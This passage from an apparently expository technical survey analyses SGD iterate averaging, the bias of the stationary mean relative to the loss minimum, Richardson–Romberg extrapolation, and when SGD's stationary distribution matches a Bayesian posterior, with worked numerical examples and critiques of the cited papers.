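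- **Finite variance.** If the noise variance is infinite, there is no Cramér–Rao bound to attain. *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* proves a weaker result for that case: the limiting distribution of the average is, in every direction, no wider than that of the last iterate at its fastest rate.

It is also a statement about the limit of many steps, and the approach to that limit can be slow.

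### Steep and flat directions in a finite window

We return to the example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1. We assume SGD has reached its stationary distribution, and we average the next 1,900 iterates.

In the steep direction, one independent sample takes (2 − ελ)/(ελ) = 19 steps, so the window is equivalent to 100 independent samples. Averaging reduces the variance about 100-fold, from 0.00526 to 0.000052. In the flat direction, one independent sample takes 1,999 steps, which is longer than the window. The long-window formula therefore fails, predicting a variance of 0.526, which is more than the 0.500 of a single iterate. The full sum of correlations gives 0.291, so 58% of the variance remains.

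A single iterate can have a smaller error than the long-window formula gives because the formula includes only the information in the window's own minibatches. A stationary iterate contains information from many earlier steps, about the last 1,000 in this direction. SGD had to process those examples before the window began.

The excess loss before and after averaging is:

| | One iterate | Average of 1,900 iterates |
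|---|---|---|
| Steep direction | 0.00263 | 0.00003 |
| Flat direction | 0.00250 | 0.00145 |
| Total | 0.00513 | 0.00148 |

Averaging reduces the total error by 71%, and 98% of the remaining error is in the flat direction. Ten times as many steps would increase the reduction to 95%.

These percentages assume equal noise in both directions. If the noise matched the curvature (C = A), the flat direction would have a hundredth of the sharp direction's noise variance and contribute about 1% of the initial excess loss. The same 1,900-step average would then remove 98.5% of the total excess loss but leave 58% of the variance in the flat direction. So a large drop in loss after averaging doesn't show that the average is close to the minimum in every direction.

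### How long should the window be, and how far apart the checkpoints?

For small steps, the fraction of variance that remains depends only on u = ελT, the length of the window in units of the direction's relaxation time, 1/(ελ). The finite-window formula of Mandt and colleagues reduces to

fraction remaining = 2/u − 2(1 − e^(−u))/u²

in a single direction.

| ελT | Variance remaining |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% |
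| 1 | 74% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 2% |

Averaging over T steps therefore removes much of the error in directions with curvature well above 1/(εT) and almost none in directions with curvature well below it. The inverse learning rate is also the natural unit for the window's length when the rate decreases. In a theorem in *Estimation of Systemic Shortfall Risk Measure using Stochastic Algorithms* (2022), the window is s divided by the current learning rate, for a chosen number s, and the covariance differs from the optimal one by a term of order 1/s.

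It also helps to explain why convergence to Polyak and Juditsky's limit can be slow. If the learning rate falls as t^(−γ), a run of n steps is about n^(1−γ) of these units long. *Sharp Gaussian approximation for Polyak–Ruppert averaged linear stochastic approximation* (2026) discusses earlier bounds on the error from replacing the actual covariance with its limit. These bounds include a term of order n^(γ−1), the inverse of that length. According to *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, a quadratic example shows that this term can't generally be removed.

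Increasing a fixed rate ε can help only so much, because stability requires ε to stay below 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the flattest direction, ελT is therefore less than 2T divided by the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. To reach ελT = 10 there, the window must contain more than five times as many steps as the condition number, or over five million steps for a condition number of a million. Mandt and colleagues derive a similar restriction for windows of one pass through the data, and suggest a preconditioner close to A⁻¹ if the data set is too small to meet it. A preconditioner can change how soon the limiting covariance applies, but not the covariance itself.

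The spacing of the checkpoints matters much less than the length of the window. The table below compares several averages in the two-direction example, again with equal noise:

| What goes into the average | Variance left, steep | Variance left, flat | Excess loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 successive iterates | 73% | 99.7% | 14% |
| 10 iterates, 190 steps apart | 10% | 59% | 66% |
| 19 iterates, 100 steps apart | 5.3% | 58% | 69% |
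| All 1,900 iterates | 1.0% | 58% | 71% |
| All 19,000 iterates of a longer run | 0.1% | 10% | 95% |

Averaging ten iterates spread over 1,900 steps works almost as well as averaging all 1,900, but ten successive iterates are nearly copies of one another, so averaging them helps little. Skipping iterates reduces precision mainly in steep directions, where the skipped ones would have been nearly independent. In flat directions, they would have added almost nothing.

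This supports the design of SWA. At a constant learning rate, Izmailov and colleagues add one checkpoint to the average per epoch (a pass through the training data), which in their setting is hundreds of steps. They keep a running average, which needs memory for only one extra copy of the weights, however many checkpoints it includes. Adding checkpoints more often would not make the average worse, but covering more steps would usually improve it more.

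### Does the average move inside the shell?

Dividing each direction by its standard deviation turns the ellipsoid that Izmailov and colleagues describe into a thin spherical shell. The squared distance of a sample from the centre is then a sum of d squared standard normal variables, with mean d and variance 2d. For large d, the distance is close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. With a million weights, practically every sample lies between 997 and 1,003 units from the centre.

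The vectors from the centre to two independent samples are also nearly perpendicular, because the products of their coordinates mostly cancel. By Pythagoras, the sum of k perpendicular vectors of length √d has length √(kd), so their average is √(d/k) from the centre. In a million dimensions, averaging 10 samples reduces the distance from 1,000 to about 316, and averaging 100 reduces it to 100. Getting within one unit of the centre takes about a million independent samples.

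The average does move inward, as Izmailov and colleagues say, and it converges to the centre as k grows without limit. For any realistic k, however, it lies on a smaller shell around the centre and almost never at the centre itself. The remaining distance matters less than its size suggests, because the excess loss depends on squared distance and falls by a factor of k on average.

Averaging reduces the mean squared distance to the minimum by a factor of k whatever the number of weights. With a single weight, an individual iterate still often lies closer to the minimum than the average does. In a million dimensions this practically never happens, so high dimension makes the improvement reliable but doesn't increase the factor.

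The weaker step in the argument is the assumption that the iterates are independent. Suppose half of a million weights behave like the steep direction of the example and half like the flat one. After 1,900 steps, the average lies at a scaled distance of about 544 from the centre. If the window were equivalent to 100 independent samples for every weight, as it is for the steep half, the distance would be 100. It is larger because the flat half has hardly moved towards the centre, while the steep half has moved nearly all the way.

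### Are equal weights the best choice?

If the samples are independent and each has variance v, a weighted average with weights w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1 has variance v(w₁² + … + w_k²), which is smallest when all the weights are equal.

Unequal weights estimate the centre of a correlated stationary series slightly better than a uniform average does. If we know ρ, the best linear estimate gives the first and last iterates a weight of 1 each and every iterate in between a weight of 1 − ρ = ελ, before we rescale the weights to add up to 1. The first iterate is a full draw from the stationary distribution. Each later one mostly repeats the one before it, and adds only as much information as 1/19 of an independent draw in the steep direction, or 1/1,999 in the flat one. The last iterate gets the same weight as the first because a stationary series of this kind has the same statistics when run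 backwards.

Over 1,900 steps, the best averaging weights give the same variance as averaging 1 + 1,899/19 ≈ 101 independent samples in the steep direction and 1 + 1,899/1,999 ≈ 1.95 in the flat one. This variance is 0.4% lower than with equal weights in the steep direction and 12% lower in the flat one. In the flat direction, the first and last iterates together receive 51% of the total weight.

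Even the 12% gain is hard to obtain, because the best weights differ from direction to direction and depend on the unknown curvature. Applying the flat direction's weights to the whole model would make the variance in the steep direction nearly 14 times as large as with equal weights and raise the total excess loss by 11%. Equal weights are never far from the best in a long window and require no knowledge of the Hessian.

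### When should averaging begin?

The case for equal weights assumes that the iterates are already stationary. If SGD starts at a displacement x₀ from the minimum, the average over the first T steps has a bias of about x₀/(ελT), because the early iterates still lie on the side where training began. The squared bias falls as 1/T², faster than the variance, as Dieuleveut and colleagues' expansion for least-squares regression shows, but it can dominate for a long time in flat directions. A higher ε reduces the bias because the iterates move away from the starting point sooner. For a quadratic loss, this is the main advantage of combining a high learning rate with averaging.

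Lakshmanan (2026), in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods*, describes the usual remedy, tail averaging, which discards the early iterates and averages only the later ones. Jain and colleagues (2018) analysed it for least-squares regression, and Dieuleveut and colleagues cite their work as improving the dependence on the starting point. The flat direction of the example shows what is gained and lost. Let SGD start at a displacement of 5, about seven stationary standard deviations. The mean squared error is:

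| What goes into the estimate | Run of 10,000 steps | Run of 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Last iterate only | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| All iterates | 0.335 | 0.0124 |
| Last half | 0.160 | 0.0196 |
| All but the first 5,000 | 0.160 | 0.0104 |

In the shorter run, the starting point causes three quarters of the full average's error, and discarding the first half of the iterates cuts the total error by more than half. In the longer run, the starting point hardly matters, and discarding half of the iterates throws away useful data. The number of steps to discard should therefore depend on the relaxation time, here 1,000 steps, not on the length of the run. After five relaxation times, a starting displacement shrinks to less than 1% of its original size.

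In a large model nobody knows the longest relaxation time, so people choose when to start averaging by rule of thumb. Izmailov and colleagues usually begin with a model that has completed about three quarters or all of its conventional training. In one experiment they trained from random weights at a fixed learning rate for 300 epochs and averaged only from epoch 140. If the centre is still moving when averaging starts, older checkpoints lag behind it and weighting them equally is no longer justified.

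## Is the mean of the distribution the minimum of the loss?

A longer window brings the average closer to the stationary mean, but that mean usually differs from the minimum unless the loss is quadratic. The distance between them depends on how asymmetric the loss is and how widely the iterates spread.

### Where the gradients cancel

Once SGD has reached its stationary distribution, θ(t) and θ(t+1) have the same mean. Averaging both sides of the update θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ε ĝ(θ(t)) therefore leaves E[ĝ(θ)] = 0, where E is an average over the stationary distribution and the random minibatch. A fresh minibatch gradient is unbiased wherever the weights happen to be, so the full gradient averages to zero too:

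E[g(θ)] = 0.

This condition means that the gradients average to zero over the whole distribution, which does not in general make the gradient zero at the mean. For a quadratic loss it does, because the gradient g(θ) = A(θ − θ*) is linear, so its average is its value at the mean. The condition then becomes A(mean − θ*) = 0, and since A is positive definite, the mean is θ*.

Dieuleveut and colleagues use this argument to prove that the mean and the minimum coincide for quadratic losses. The argument doesn't require the noise to be Gaussian or constant. If the noise were ten times stronger to the right of the minimum than to the left, the distribution would be lopsided and its peak might move, but its mean would stay at θ*.

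### The shift for other losses

Take one weight again, with displacement x = θ − θ* and curvature λ at the minimum. Let κ be the third derivative of the loss there, which measures how fast the curvature changes. To second order, the gradient is λx + ½κx². Its average has to be zero, so

λE[x] + ½κE[x²] = 0, and therefore E[x] ≈ −κE[x²]/(2λ).

For small steps E[x²] is about εc/(2Sλ), which gives

mean − θ* ≈ −εcκ/(4Sλ²).

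If κ is positive, the loss is steeper to the right of the minimum, and the mean lies to the left, on the flatter side. The distance between the mean and the minimum has λ² in its denominator, so it is largest in flat directions, unless the curvature also changes more slowly there.

With many weights, the same steps lead to

mean − θ* ≈ −½ A⁻¹ L‴Σ.

Here L‴Σ is the vector whose entry for weight l is the sum over all i and j of Σᵢⱼ times the third derivative of the loss with respect to weights i, j and l. Σ is proportional to the learning rate, so the shift is too.

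Dieuleveut and colleagues prove in their main theorem that the error of this approximation is of order ε² for strongly convex losses with bounded second to fifth derivatives and a smoothly varying noise covariance. Pflug's earlier expansion had an error of order ε^(3/2). (The 2018 version of the theorem omits the factor −½ from the formula, but the equation it comes from in the proof includes it.) The mean is thus at a distance of order ε from the minimum, while a single iterate is typically at a distance of order √ε.

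The condition E[g(θ)] = 0 also means that a blurred version of the loss has zero gradient at the stationary mean. The blurred loss at each point is the average of the original loss over a cloud centred there, with the same size and shape as the cloud of iterates. Its gradient at the stationary mean is therefore the average gradient over the iterates, which is zero. If the loss is convex, the average of the iterates converges to the minimum of the blurred loss rather than the minimum of the original.

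### An example with an exponential

The loss L(θ) = exp(θ) − θ rises steeply to the right and approaches a straight line on the left. Its minimum is at 0, where both the curvature and the third derivative are 1. Let the minibatch size be S = 10 and the noise variance of a single example be c = 1 everywhere.

At ε = 0.1 the variance of the iterates is about 0.00526, so the mean lies about 0.0026 to the left of the minimum. The condition E[g(θ)] = 0 confirms this: it requires exp(θ) to average 1, and for a Gaussian with variance v that happens when the mean is exactly −v/2. (This loss is not strongly convex far to the left, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, but the iterates practically never go there.)

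A shift of 0.0026 is less than 4% of the iterates' standard deviation, so it only becomes visible once averaging has removed nearly all of the scatter. After T steps, the random error of the average has a standard deviation of about 1/√(10T) here, which falls to the size of the shift after about 14,000 steps.

| Learning rate | Standard deviation of the iterates | Shift of the mean | Steps until the shift equals the random error |
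|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.0056 | 3,200 |
| 0.1 | 0.073 | 0.0026 | 14,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.00025 | 1.6 million |

Beyond that point, more steps at the same learning rate help little. With a tenfold lower rate, it takes about a hundred times as many steps to reach that point, but the influence of the starting weights also takes ten times as many steps to fade. With momentum, that point comes sooner. The average gradient must still be zero, but a damping of μ = 0.1 makes the variance, and therefore the shift of the mean from the minimum, about ten times as large.

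The training loss at the stationary mean is only slightly above the minimum. At ε = 0.1 its excess loss is 0.0000035, about 760 times less than the average of 0.0026 for a single iterate. In general, the excess loss is of order ε² at the mean and averages order ε for a single iterate.

### Cancelling the shift

Because the shift is nearly proportional to ε, two runs are enough to remove most of it. Run SGD at rates ε and 2ε, average each run, and compute

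2 × (average at ε) − (average at 2ε).

At learning rates ε and 2ε, the mean is shifted from the minimum by about εΔ and 2εΔ, for some fixed vector Δ. Doubling the first mean and subtracting the second cancels these shifts and leaves an error of order ε². This is Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, a standard method in numerical analysis, which Dieuleveut and colleagues applied to SGD. In the example, the means at learning rates 0.1 and 0.2 are −0.00263 and −0.00556, so the combination is about 0.0003, which is on the other side of the minimum and roughly a ninth as far from it as the mean at 0.1.

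They tested the method on logistic regression with simulated data, using 10 million observations and 12 or 4 weights. Without averaging, halving the learning rate halved the level at which the error stopped falling. With averaging it cut that level to about a quarter, as an excess loss of order ε² predicts. The extrapolated average levelled off much lower still. It also did much better early on than SGD with rates falling as 1/√t, because it forgot the starting point faster. A third run at 4ε allows the combination

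(8/3) × (average at ε) − 2 × (average at 2ε) + (1/3) × (average at 4ε),

which also cancels the ε² term. In their experiment the error of this estimate was still falling at the end.

Extrapolation can increase the random error if the two runs use independent minibatches. The leading part of an average's random error depends on the minibatches but not on the learning rate. If both runs use the same minibatches, doubling one average doubles this error, subtracting the other removes one copy, and the variance stays the same. With independent minibatches, the variance is 4 + 1 = 5 times as large. Sheshukova, Belomestny and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent with the Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, recommend shared samples for this reason.

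They also worked out how to choose the learning rate when the number of steps n is known in advance. For strongly convex losses, the error of the plain average consists of the optimal term, of order 1/√n, and several smaller ones. The shift contributes a term of order ε, which grows with the learning rate. Another term, of order 1/(n√ε), shrinks as the rate rises. The two balance at ε = n^(−2/3), where both are of order n^(−2/3). Under their assumptions, extrapolation reduces the first term to order ε^(3/2), so the best rate rises to n^(−1/2) and the extra error falls to order n^(−3/4), the best order known for methods that use only gradients. Ignoring constants, the best rate for a million steps would be 0.001 with extrapolation and 0.0001 without it. The effect of the starting point also fades ten times faster at the higher rate.

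In their numerical check, they minimize θ² + cos θ with added Gaussian noise and find that the error beyond the leading term shrinks at the predicted rate. Both the loss and the noise are symmetric about zero, so the stationary mean is at the minimum for every learning rate and there is no shift to cancel. The experiment therefore tests only the size of the remaining random terms.

### Confidence intervals

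Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, turn the extrapolated average into a statistical estimate with error bars. Their analysis relies on the kind of coupling that proves convergence to a stationary distribution. They no longer require each example's loss to be convex, only the average loss to be strongly convex, but their limit on the learning rate can be much stricter.

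From this they prove a central limit theorem for the uniform average from any starting point: as the number of steps T grows, √T times the difference between the average and the stationary mean approaches a Gaussian. They also expand the shift to one more order, as εΔ₁ + ε²Δ₂ plus a remainder of order ε^(5/2), which justifies the three-rate correction. Their procedure runs three copies of SGD on shared samples and combines the averages. It estimates the long-run covariance during training from blocks of successive iterates, without storing the iterates.

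They then measured how often nominal 95% intervals contained their target in 500 simulated runs. These are the results at a base learning rate of 0.025, with the better of their two covariance estimates:

| Linear regression: steps | Coverage | Logistic regression: steps | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 28.6% | 50,000 | 18.4% |
| 10,000 | 40.8% | 100,000 | 32.8% |
| 50,000 | 85.4% | 500,000 | 72.2% |
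| 100,000 | 95.4% | 1,000,000 | 91.4% |

The intervals have close to their nominal coverage in the longest runs but are badly misleading in the short ones. The starting point is probably part of the reason, because the average includes every iterate from the first step on. In the shortest runs, coverage was lowest at the smallest learning rate, where the effect of the starting point fades most slowly. By the theorem, the starting point doesn't matter in the limit, but 50,000 steps were not close to the limit in a logistic regression.

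These intervals are for the extrapolated stationary mean rather than θ*. In linear regression the two are equal, so only the logistic experiment involves a shift. The difference that remains there after extrapolation is of order ε^(5/2), and a long enough run would produce intervals narrower than that.

### Losses with several minima

Without convexity, the average can still converge reliably, but to a point of little interest. Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime*, replace strong convexity with a condition on the loss far from the origin, called dissipativity:

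⟨θ, g(θ)⟩ ≥ a‖θ‖² − b, for some positive a and b.

The gradient must point back towards the middle region when the weights are far from it, but the loss can have any number of bumps within that region. If the learning rate is small enough and there is a limit on how fast the gradient and the noise grow, SGD provably has a unique stationary distribution, and a central limit theorem holds for the average around that distribution's mean. The proof also requires noise that has a probability density and can push the weights in any direction. Minibatches from a finite training set don't meet this requirement, because they produce only finitely many different gradients at each point.

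The loss θ² + 10 sin θ is dissipative and has minima near −1.3 and 3.8. If SGD spent half its time around each, the central limit theorem would still apply, but the stationary mean would be near 1.3, where the loss is higher than at either minimum.

Under these general conditions, Yu and colleagues can only show that the stationary mean is within a constant distance of a point with zero gradient, and a smaller learning rate doesn't reduce that constant. With further assumptions about the loss near such points, their bounds do depend on the learning rate. For a neural network, the formula −½A⁻¹L‴Σ therefore holds at best while the iterates stay around one minimum.

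### Correlated data

The identity E[g(θ)] = 0 relied on minibatches drawn independently of the current weights. If successive examples are correlated, as when they come from one continuous recording, the current weights carry information about the next example. The next gradient is then biased given the weights, and the mean of the distribution can differ from the minimum even for a quadratic loss.

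Huo, Chen and Xie (2022), in *Bias and Extrapolation in Markovian Linear Stochastic Approximation with Constant Stepsizes*, analysed this case for data that follow a Markov chain. If the example at step t has Hessian Aₜ, the stationary average of Aₜθ now differs from the product of the averages of Aₜ and θ by their covariance. Earlier examples moved θ by an amount of order ε, so the covariance and the shift are both of order ε. The shift is zero if all examples have the same Hessian. In the toy problem with two examples, for instance, SGD could draw the same example many times in a row and its stationary mean would still be 0.

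For reversible chains, Huo and colleagues show that the shift is roughly proportional to the mixing time, the number of steps after which the data are nearly independent of their past. Averaging does not reduce the shift, but extrapolating across learning rates does, because the shift is a power series in ε and each additional learning rate removes one more term.

### Can the shift help on new data?

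The shift is an error in locating θ*, the minimum of the training loss, but the aim is usually to do well on new examples. *Asymmetric Valleys* (He, Huang and Yuan, 2019) argues that a point on the flatter side of the minimum generalizes better than the minimum itself, and that this helps explain the success of SWA. Izmailov and colleagues found that SWA had higher training loss but better test accuracy than ordinary SGD.

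Their argument assumes that the test loss looks like the training loss moved sideways by an unknown amount, with both directions equally likely. Suppose the slope is at least cp on the steep side and at most p on the flat side, with c > 1. Now move the weights a distance l from the training minimum towards the flat side. If the test valley has moved towards the flat side, the weights were on its steep wall, and the move saves at least cpl. If it has moved the other way, the move costs at most pl. The average gain is at least

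(c − 1)pl/2,

less an allowance for how imperfectly the two losses match. Their theorem adds up such gains over several directions.

"Asymmetric Valleys" analyses uniform averaging of SGD's weights in a one-dimensional valley where the slope stays above some positive value on one side and is much steeper on the other. SGD spends more time on the flatter side, so the average ends up there. The average can be much further from the minimum than it would be in a smooth bowl. If the two sides are exactly straight and the noise is the same everywhere, dividing all positions by the learning rate ε removes ε from the update. The shift of the average and the spread of the weights are then both proportional to ε, so lowering the learning rate doesn't make the shift small relative to the spread.

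He et al. looked for asymmetric valleys in three image classifiers (ResNet-110, ResNet-164 and DenseNet-100) trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small labelled images. In all five runs of each combination, they found directions in which one side was more than twice as steep as the other. In one direction for ResNet-110, the ratio was 7.5 at distances between 1.2 and 2.5 from the solution. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal signals using the statistics of each minibatch, appeared to be a major cause of the asymmetry.

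They also compared training and test loss along an asymmetric direction in ResNet-110. Shifting the test curve sideways by 0.4 reduced the largest gap between the curves from 0.223 to 0.0335. This is good evidence that the two losses are shifted relative to each other along that direction.

The rest of the case is weaker:

- The asymmetric directions came from random vectors whose entries were all positive. Random vectors with entries of both signs usually gave no asymmetry.
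- He and colleagues could not verify that their SGD solutions were local minima. Even a symmetric quadratic valley looks asymmetric from a point partway up one side.
- The theorem needs a displacement at least as large as the distance at which the asymmetry begins. That distance was 1.2 and 2 in their reported examples, while the measured displacement was 0.4, although these figures may come from different directions.
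- One matching pair of curves can show that the test loss is displaced, but not that both directions are equally likely.

Even if the assumption of random displacement is correct, SGD can shift the weights too far. Let D be the covariance of the displacement between training and test loss. For a smooth loss, the expansion used above gives the best position as θ* − ½A⁻¹L‴D, which is the formula for the stationary mean with D in place of Σ. If Σ equals D, averaging finds the best position. If Σ is more than twice D, the mean is a worse position than θ*. The learning rate and the minibatch size determine Σ but have no effect on D, so the two need not be equal.

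The possible gain is also small unless the valley is very lopsided. In the exponential example with D equal to Σ, random displacement raises the expected test loss at the training minimum by about 0.0026, and moving to the best position reduces that increase by only 0.0000035.

The argument doesn't apply when SGD sees each example only once. Its gradients are then unbiased estimates of the gradient of the expected loss on new data, which is how Dieuleveut and colleagues define the loss in their machine-learning setting. θ* is therefore already the best nearby point for new examples, and shifting away from it increases the expected loss.

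## When does the distribution match a Bayesian posterior?

If the iterates scatter around θ* about as widely as a Bayesian posterior, we can also use a single run of SGD to estimate how uncertain the weights are. Mandt and colleagues originally aimed for this match.

### The posterior near its peak

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior p(θ), a distribution describing which weights are plausible before seeing the data. The model gives each example a probability p(xₙ|θ), and the posterior is proportional to the prior times the product of these probabilities. If the loss of example n is

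ℓₙ(θ) = −log p(xₙ|θ) − (1/N) log p(θ),

the N losses add up to minus the logarithm of that product, so the posterior is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)). Close to the minimum L is quadratic, which makes the posterior a Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance A⁻¹/N. More data or more curvature makes it narrower.

SGD's covariance also depends on the gradient noise. If the noise is independent along the eigenvectors of A, with variance c in a direction of curvature λ, the posterior variance in that direction is 1/(Nλ) and SGD's is about εc/(2Sλ). Their ratio is

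SGD variance / posterior variance = εNc/(2S).

The curvature cancels, so if c is the same in every direction, one learning rate makes the two distributions equal. Any other small rate gives a tempered posterior, which is the posterior raised to some power and rescaled. For example, with N = 50,000, S = 100 and c = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 makes the variance 25 times the posterior's.

If c varies between directions, no single learning rate makes SGD match the posterior in all of them. This happens even when the model is correct, because then C = A and SGD spreads equally in all directions, while the posterior is wider in the flatter ones.

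### The best single learning rate

Mandt and colleagues measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/f) over draws from SGD's distribution q, where f is the posterior. It is zero only if the two are identical. For two Gaussians with the same mean and D weights it equals

KL(q‖f) = ½ [N Tr(AΣ) − log|NAΣ| − D],

where |·| is the determinant. The learning rate enters in two places. Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives Tr(AΣ) = (ε/2S) Tr C. And since Σ is proportional to ε/S, log|Σ| is D log(ε/S) plus a constant. So

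KL(q‖f) = (N/4)(ε/S) Tr C − (D/2) log(ε/S) + constant,

and setting the derivative with respect to ε/S to zero gives

ε* = 2SD / (N Tr C).

With N = 50,000, S = 100 and an average noise variance Tr C/D of 1, ε* is 0.004. At this learning rate, SGD's average excess loss is D/(2N), the same as the posterior's.

Even when SGD matches the posterior's average excess loss, its variance in individual directions can be badly wrong. For a correct model with curvatures 1 and 0.01, SGD at ε* has about twice the posterior variance in the steep direction and only 2% of it in the flat one. The reverse divergence, KL(f‖q), penalizes a distribution that is too narrow much more heavily. Mandt and colleagues can minimize it only when A and Σ commute, in which case the best rate is (2S/(ND)) Tr(C⁻¹). In this example, that rate is about 25 times ε* and gives 50 times the posterior variance in the steep direction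 and half of it in the flat one.

### Matching every direction

A preconditioner H in place of the learning rate allows a different step size in each direction. The covariance equation becomes

HAΣ + ΣAH = (1/S) HCH.

With H = (2S/N) C⁻¹, the right side becomes (2/N)H. The left side also equals (2/N)H when Σ is the posterior covariance A⁻¹/N, so under the four assumptions SGD samples from the exact posterior. Noisy directions get smaller steps, which removes the factor c from the ratio above.

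Computing this preconditioner requires C but not the Hessian. Mandt and colleagues estimate C during training from the difference between one example's gradient and the minibatch gradient. The full matrix has D² entries, so for large models they suggest a diagonal version with entries 2S/(NCₖₖ).

The match is exact only in continuous time, because discrete steps increase the variance, as *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (2026) also notes. For the preconditioner above and a correct model, they multiply the variance by 1/(1 − S/N), an increase of 0.2% when N = 50,000 and S = 100.

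Negrea, Yang and colleagues (2022) justify the preconditioner more rigorously in *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics*. They prove that, as the data set grows and the learning rate falls, the path of SGD around θ* converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. The proof doesn't require a convex loss or a correct model. In this limit, the same preconditioner, (2S/N)C⁻¹, gives the posterior covariance.

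They also question whether the posterior is the right target. If the model is wrong, the estimate θ* varies from one data set to another with covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N, which can differ greatly from the posterior's A⁻¹/N. Posterior intervals then don't have their nominal coverage. Preconditioning SGD with (2S/N)A⁻¹ gives it the covariance A⁻¹CA⁻¹/N.

### The test on three data sets

Mandt and colleagues compared their versions of SGD with other approximate methods on the wine, skin and protein regressions described earlier. They fitted a Gaussian to each method's samples and computed that Gaussian's KL divergence from a Gaussian approximation of the posterior, where a lower value means a closer match.

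| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, single learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 0.921 | 678.4 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Langevin dynamics | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Fisher scoring, diagonal | 12.8 | 0.864 | 597.4 |
| Fisher scoring, full | 0.8 | 0.005 | 1.3 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

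Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds artificial Gaussian noise to every step, chosen so that the iterates sample the posterior as the learning rate goes to zero. Mandt and colleagues ran it at the largest stable fixed learning rate. Fisher scoring combines artificial noise with a preconditioner. Variational inference fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimization.

The full preconditioner improves the match to the posterior by far the most, with or without artificial noise. Plain SGD matches it better than variational inference does on the wine and skin datasets, but its match is still poor on wine and very poor on protein.

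A divergence of 1,000 for eight weights is too large to be KL(q‖f) at ε* if the covariance of q is anywhere near its predicted value. KL(f‖q) could easily be that large, because it reaches about 1,000 if q has 1/2,000 of the posterior variance in a single direction. Mandt and colleagues don't specify which divergence their table reports, but it is probably KL(f‖q), the reverse of the one that their learning rate minimizes.

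It is also odd that the diagonal preconditioner does worse than a single learning rate on skin. A single learning rate is a special case of a diagonal preconditioner, so the best diagonal one can't be worse. Part of the reason may be that the derivation treats ΣH⁻¹ as independent of H, which isn't true in general, so the diagonal formula isn't exactly optimal. This doesn't affect the full preconditioner, because substituting it into the covariance equation confirms the match.

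*Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) uses the learning-rate idea outside machine learning, to infer an unknown function from indirect measurements. Its method runs SGD only on the components that the data inform and draws the rest from the prior.

### One pass, one posterior sample?

Averaging is a second way to approximate the posterior, and it needs no preconditioner. If the model is correct, C = A and the covariance of a long uniform average becomes A⁻¹/(TS). This equals the posterior covariance when TS = N, which means the averaging window is one pass through the data. Mandt and colleagues therefore treat the average over each pass as one approximate posterior sample. Unlike the individual iterates, these averages have the posterior's elongated shape.

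The window also has to be long enough for the averaging formula to hold. In a direction with curvature λ, the average over one pass has a fraction

1 − (1 − e^(−k))/k, with k = εNλ/S,

of the posterior variance. This is 37% for k = 1, 68% for k = 3, 90% for k = 10 and 99% for k = 100. (Mandt and colleagues' separate formula for the largest error has S/ε in the exponent instead of ε/S. Their covariance formula has it the right way up. With S/ε in the hundreds or more, the misprinted version would make the variance negative for k below 1.)

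The flattest direction has the smallest k, while stability in the steepest one keeps ε below 2/λ_max. Requiring k to be at least some value k₀ in every direction therefore means

N > (k₀/2) × S × condition number.

For a 10% error, N must exceed five times the minibatch size S times the condition number. With N = 50,000 and S = 100, the condition number can be at most 100.

Mandt and colleagues tested the sampler on a linear regression with 10 weights and 10,000 artificial examples generated from the model. They used minibatches of 10, windows of 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.003. They compared it with NUTS, a standard sampler that uses full gradients, and with Langevin dynamics using a falling learning rate.

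When the samplers started from random weights, the averaging sampler recovered more of the posterior covariance than the other two. When they started from the posterior's peak, all three did reasonably well. Averaging settled fastest but gave what Mandt and colleagues call "slightly biased estimates of the smallest variance". The formula predicts a substantial bias. The inputs had unit covariance, so λ is about 1 in every direction, k is about 3, and the variance should be about 32% too small. A learning rate of 0.03 would reduce the predicted error to 3%. The condition number was also near 1, so the test avoided the sampler's main difficulty.

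Negrea and colleagues call the claim that each pass gives one posterior sample "erroneous", because the terms it drops are not small after a single pass. Their size depends on how the learning rate changes with N, the size of the data set. When ε/S falls as 1/N, which keeps the spread of SGD's iterates equal to the posterior's, k stays constant as N grows. At ε* with a correct model, k is 2 in a direction of average curvature, and the average has only 57% of the posterior variance there. If ε/S falls more slowly than 1/N, k grows and the error disappears. So the claim can hold, but at a higher learning rate than the one that matches individual iterates to the posterior. With N = 50,000, S = 100 and λ = 1, individual iterates match the posterior at a rate of 0.004, but reducing the average's error to 10% requires a rate of 0.02.

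Mandt and colleagues also argue that no sampler relying only on noisy gradients can do fundamentally better than one sample per pass. If a sampler could draw independent posterior samples using far fewer than N gradients each, averaging many of them would locate θ* with fewer gradients than averaging SGD's iterates. That would contradict Polyak and Juditsky's optimality result. Because the argument relies on that result, it has the same exception for methods that exploit the finite training set.

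### Neural networks

The posterior of a large network can't be computed in practice, so tests have to use substitutes. The standard reference method is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In the largest attempt to use it, some runs took over 60 million epochs to converge on CIFAR-10, according to *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025). Others have since questioned whether even those runs explored the whole posterior.

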